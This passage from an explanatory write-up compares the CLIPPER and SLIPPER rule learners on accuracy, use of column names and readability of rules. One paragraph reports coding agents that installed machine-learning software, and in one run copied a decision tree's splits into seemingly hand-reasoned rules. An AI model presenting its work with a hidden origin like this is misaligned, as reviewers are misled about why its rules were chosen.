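The gains on text are much larger. On five tasks such as recognising spam and negative reviews, CLIPPER's error with 750 training documents averaged 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER. The language model may have seen those well-known datasets during training. But on a set of economics abstracts whose labels came out after the model's training data ended, CLIPPER still had a lower error (6.9% against 8.4%).

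### What the names contribute

CLIPPER can do well with few examples because it draws on the language model's prior knowledge of the subject. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names with meaningless codes, the effect varied widely from table to table. Error rose by 3.3 points for drinking water and 2.7 for telephone customers, but fell by 2.2 points for college plans.

This test used a version of CLIPPER without hints and 250 training examples. On the seven larger tables, its error rose from 23.2% to 24.8%. SLIPPER never uses the names, so its error would have stayed at 23.9%. Therefore, without meaningful names, the language model was worse at finding rules than the old search.

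It is less clear what kind of knowledge the column names let the language model use. The model may have learned that customers with monthly contracts leave more often, which would also help with a new company's data. But several of the tables are famous, and it may have memorized facts about them. A designer whose table has obscure column names should expect less benefit either way.

### Reading and correcting CLIPPER's rules

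CLIPPER's median model size ranged from 4.5 to 13.5 rules, but a few models were very long, with up to 74 rules. CLIPPER with hints had a median of 10 rules at 2,000 examples, compared with 7 for SLIPPER.

Individual rules are usually easy to follow. One predicts that a telephone customer will leave if she has fibre-optic internet and a monthly contract and pays by electronic check. But the language model can write almost any Python code, and some tasks need a lot of it. The rules for finding a single value in medical notes, such as a patient's sodium level, came to a median of about 82 lines, which a doctor could not correct without a programmer.

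Kumar and colleagues concluded that "Readable rules alone do not reveal how they were found." They asked general-purpose coding agents to write readable classifiers for the same tables. They wanted the agents to examine the data and think of rules, but didn't forbid them from running other learners. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent using OpenAI's Sol model installed existing machine-learning software. In one of those runs, it trained a decision tree and copied its splits into if-then rules. When the researchers banned this, Sol's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. So a reviewer could be wrong to assume that a language model chose a threshold for a medical reason, even if the code is clear.

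CLIPPER's rules have weights, so the effects of deleting one are as hard to foresee as in SLIPPER. Kumar and colleagues also tried a version that removes covered examples after each rule, as JRip does, and needs no weights. It was about as accurate as the weighted version, with an error of 23.0% against 23.2% at 250 examples and 22.5% against 22.4% at 1,200. However, in 76 of 380 runs it kept no rules, so every case got the default class. When it does keep rules, each is again a sufficient reason for its prediction, and an expert can edit the list as they would a two-class JRip model.
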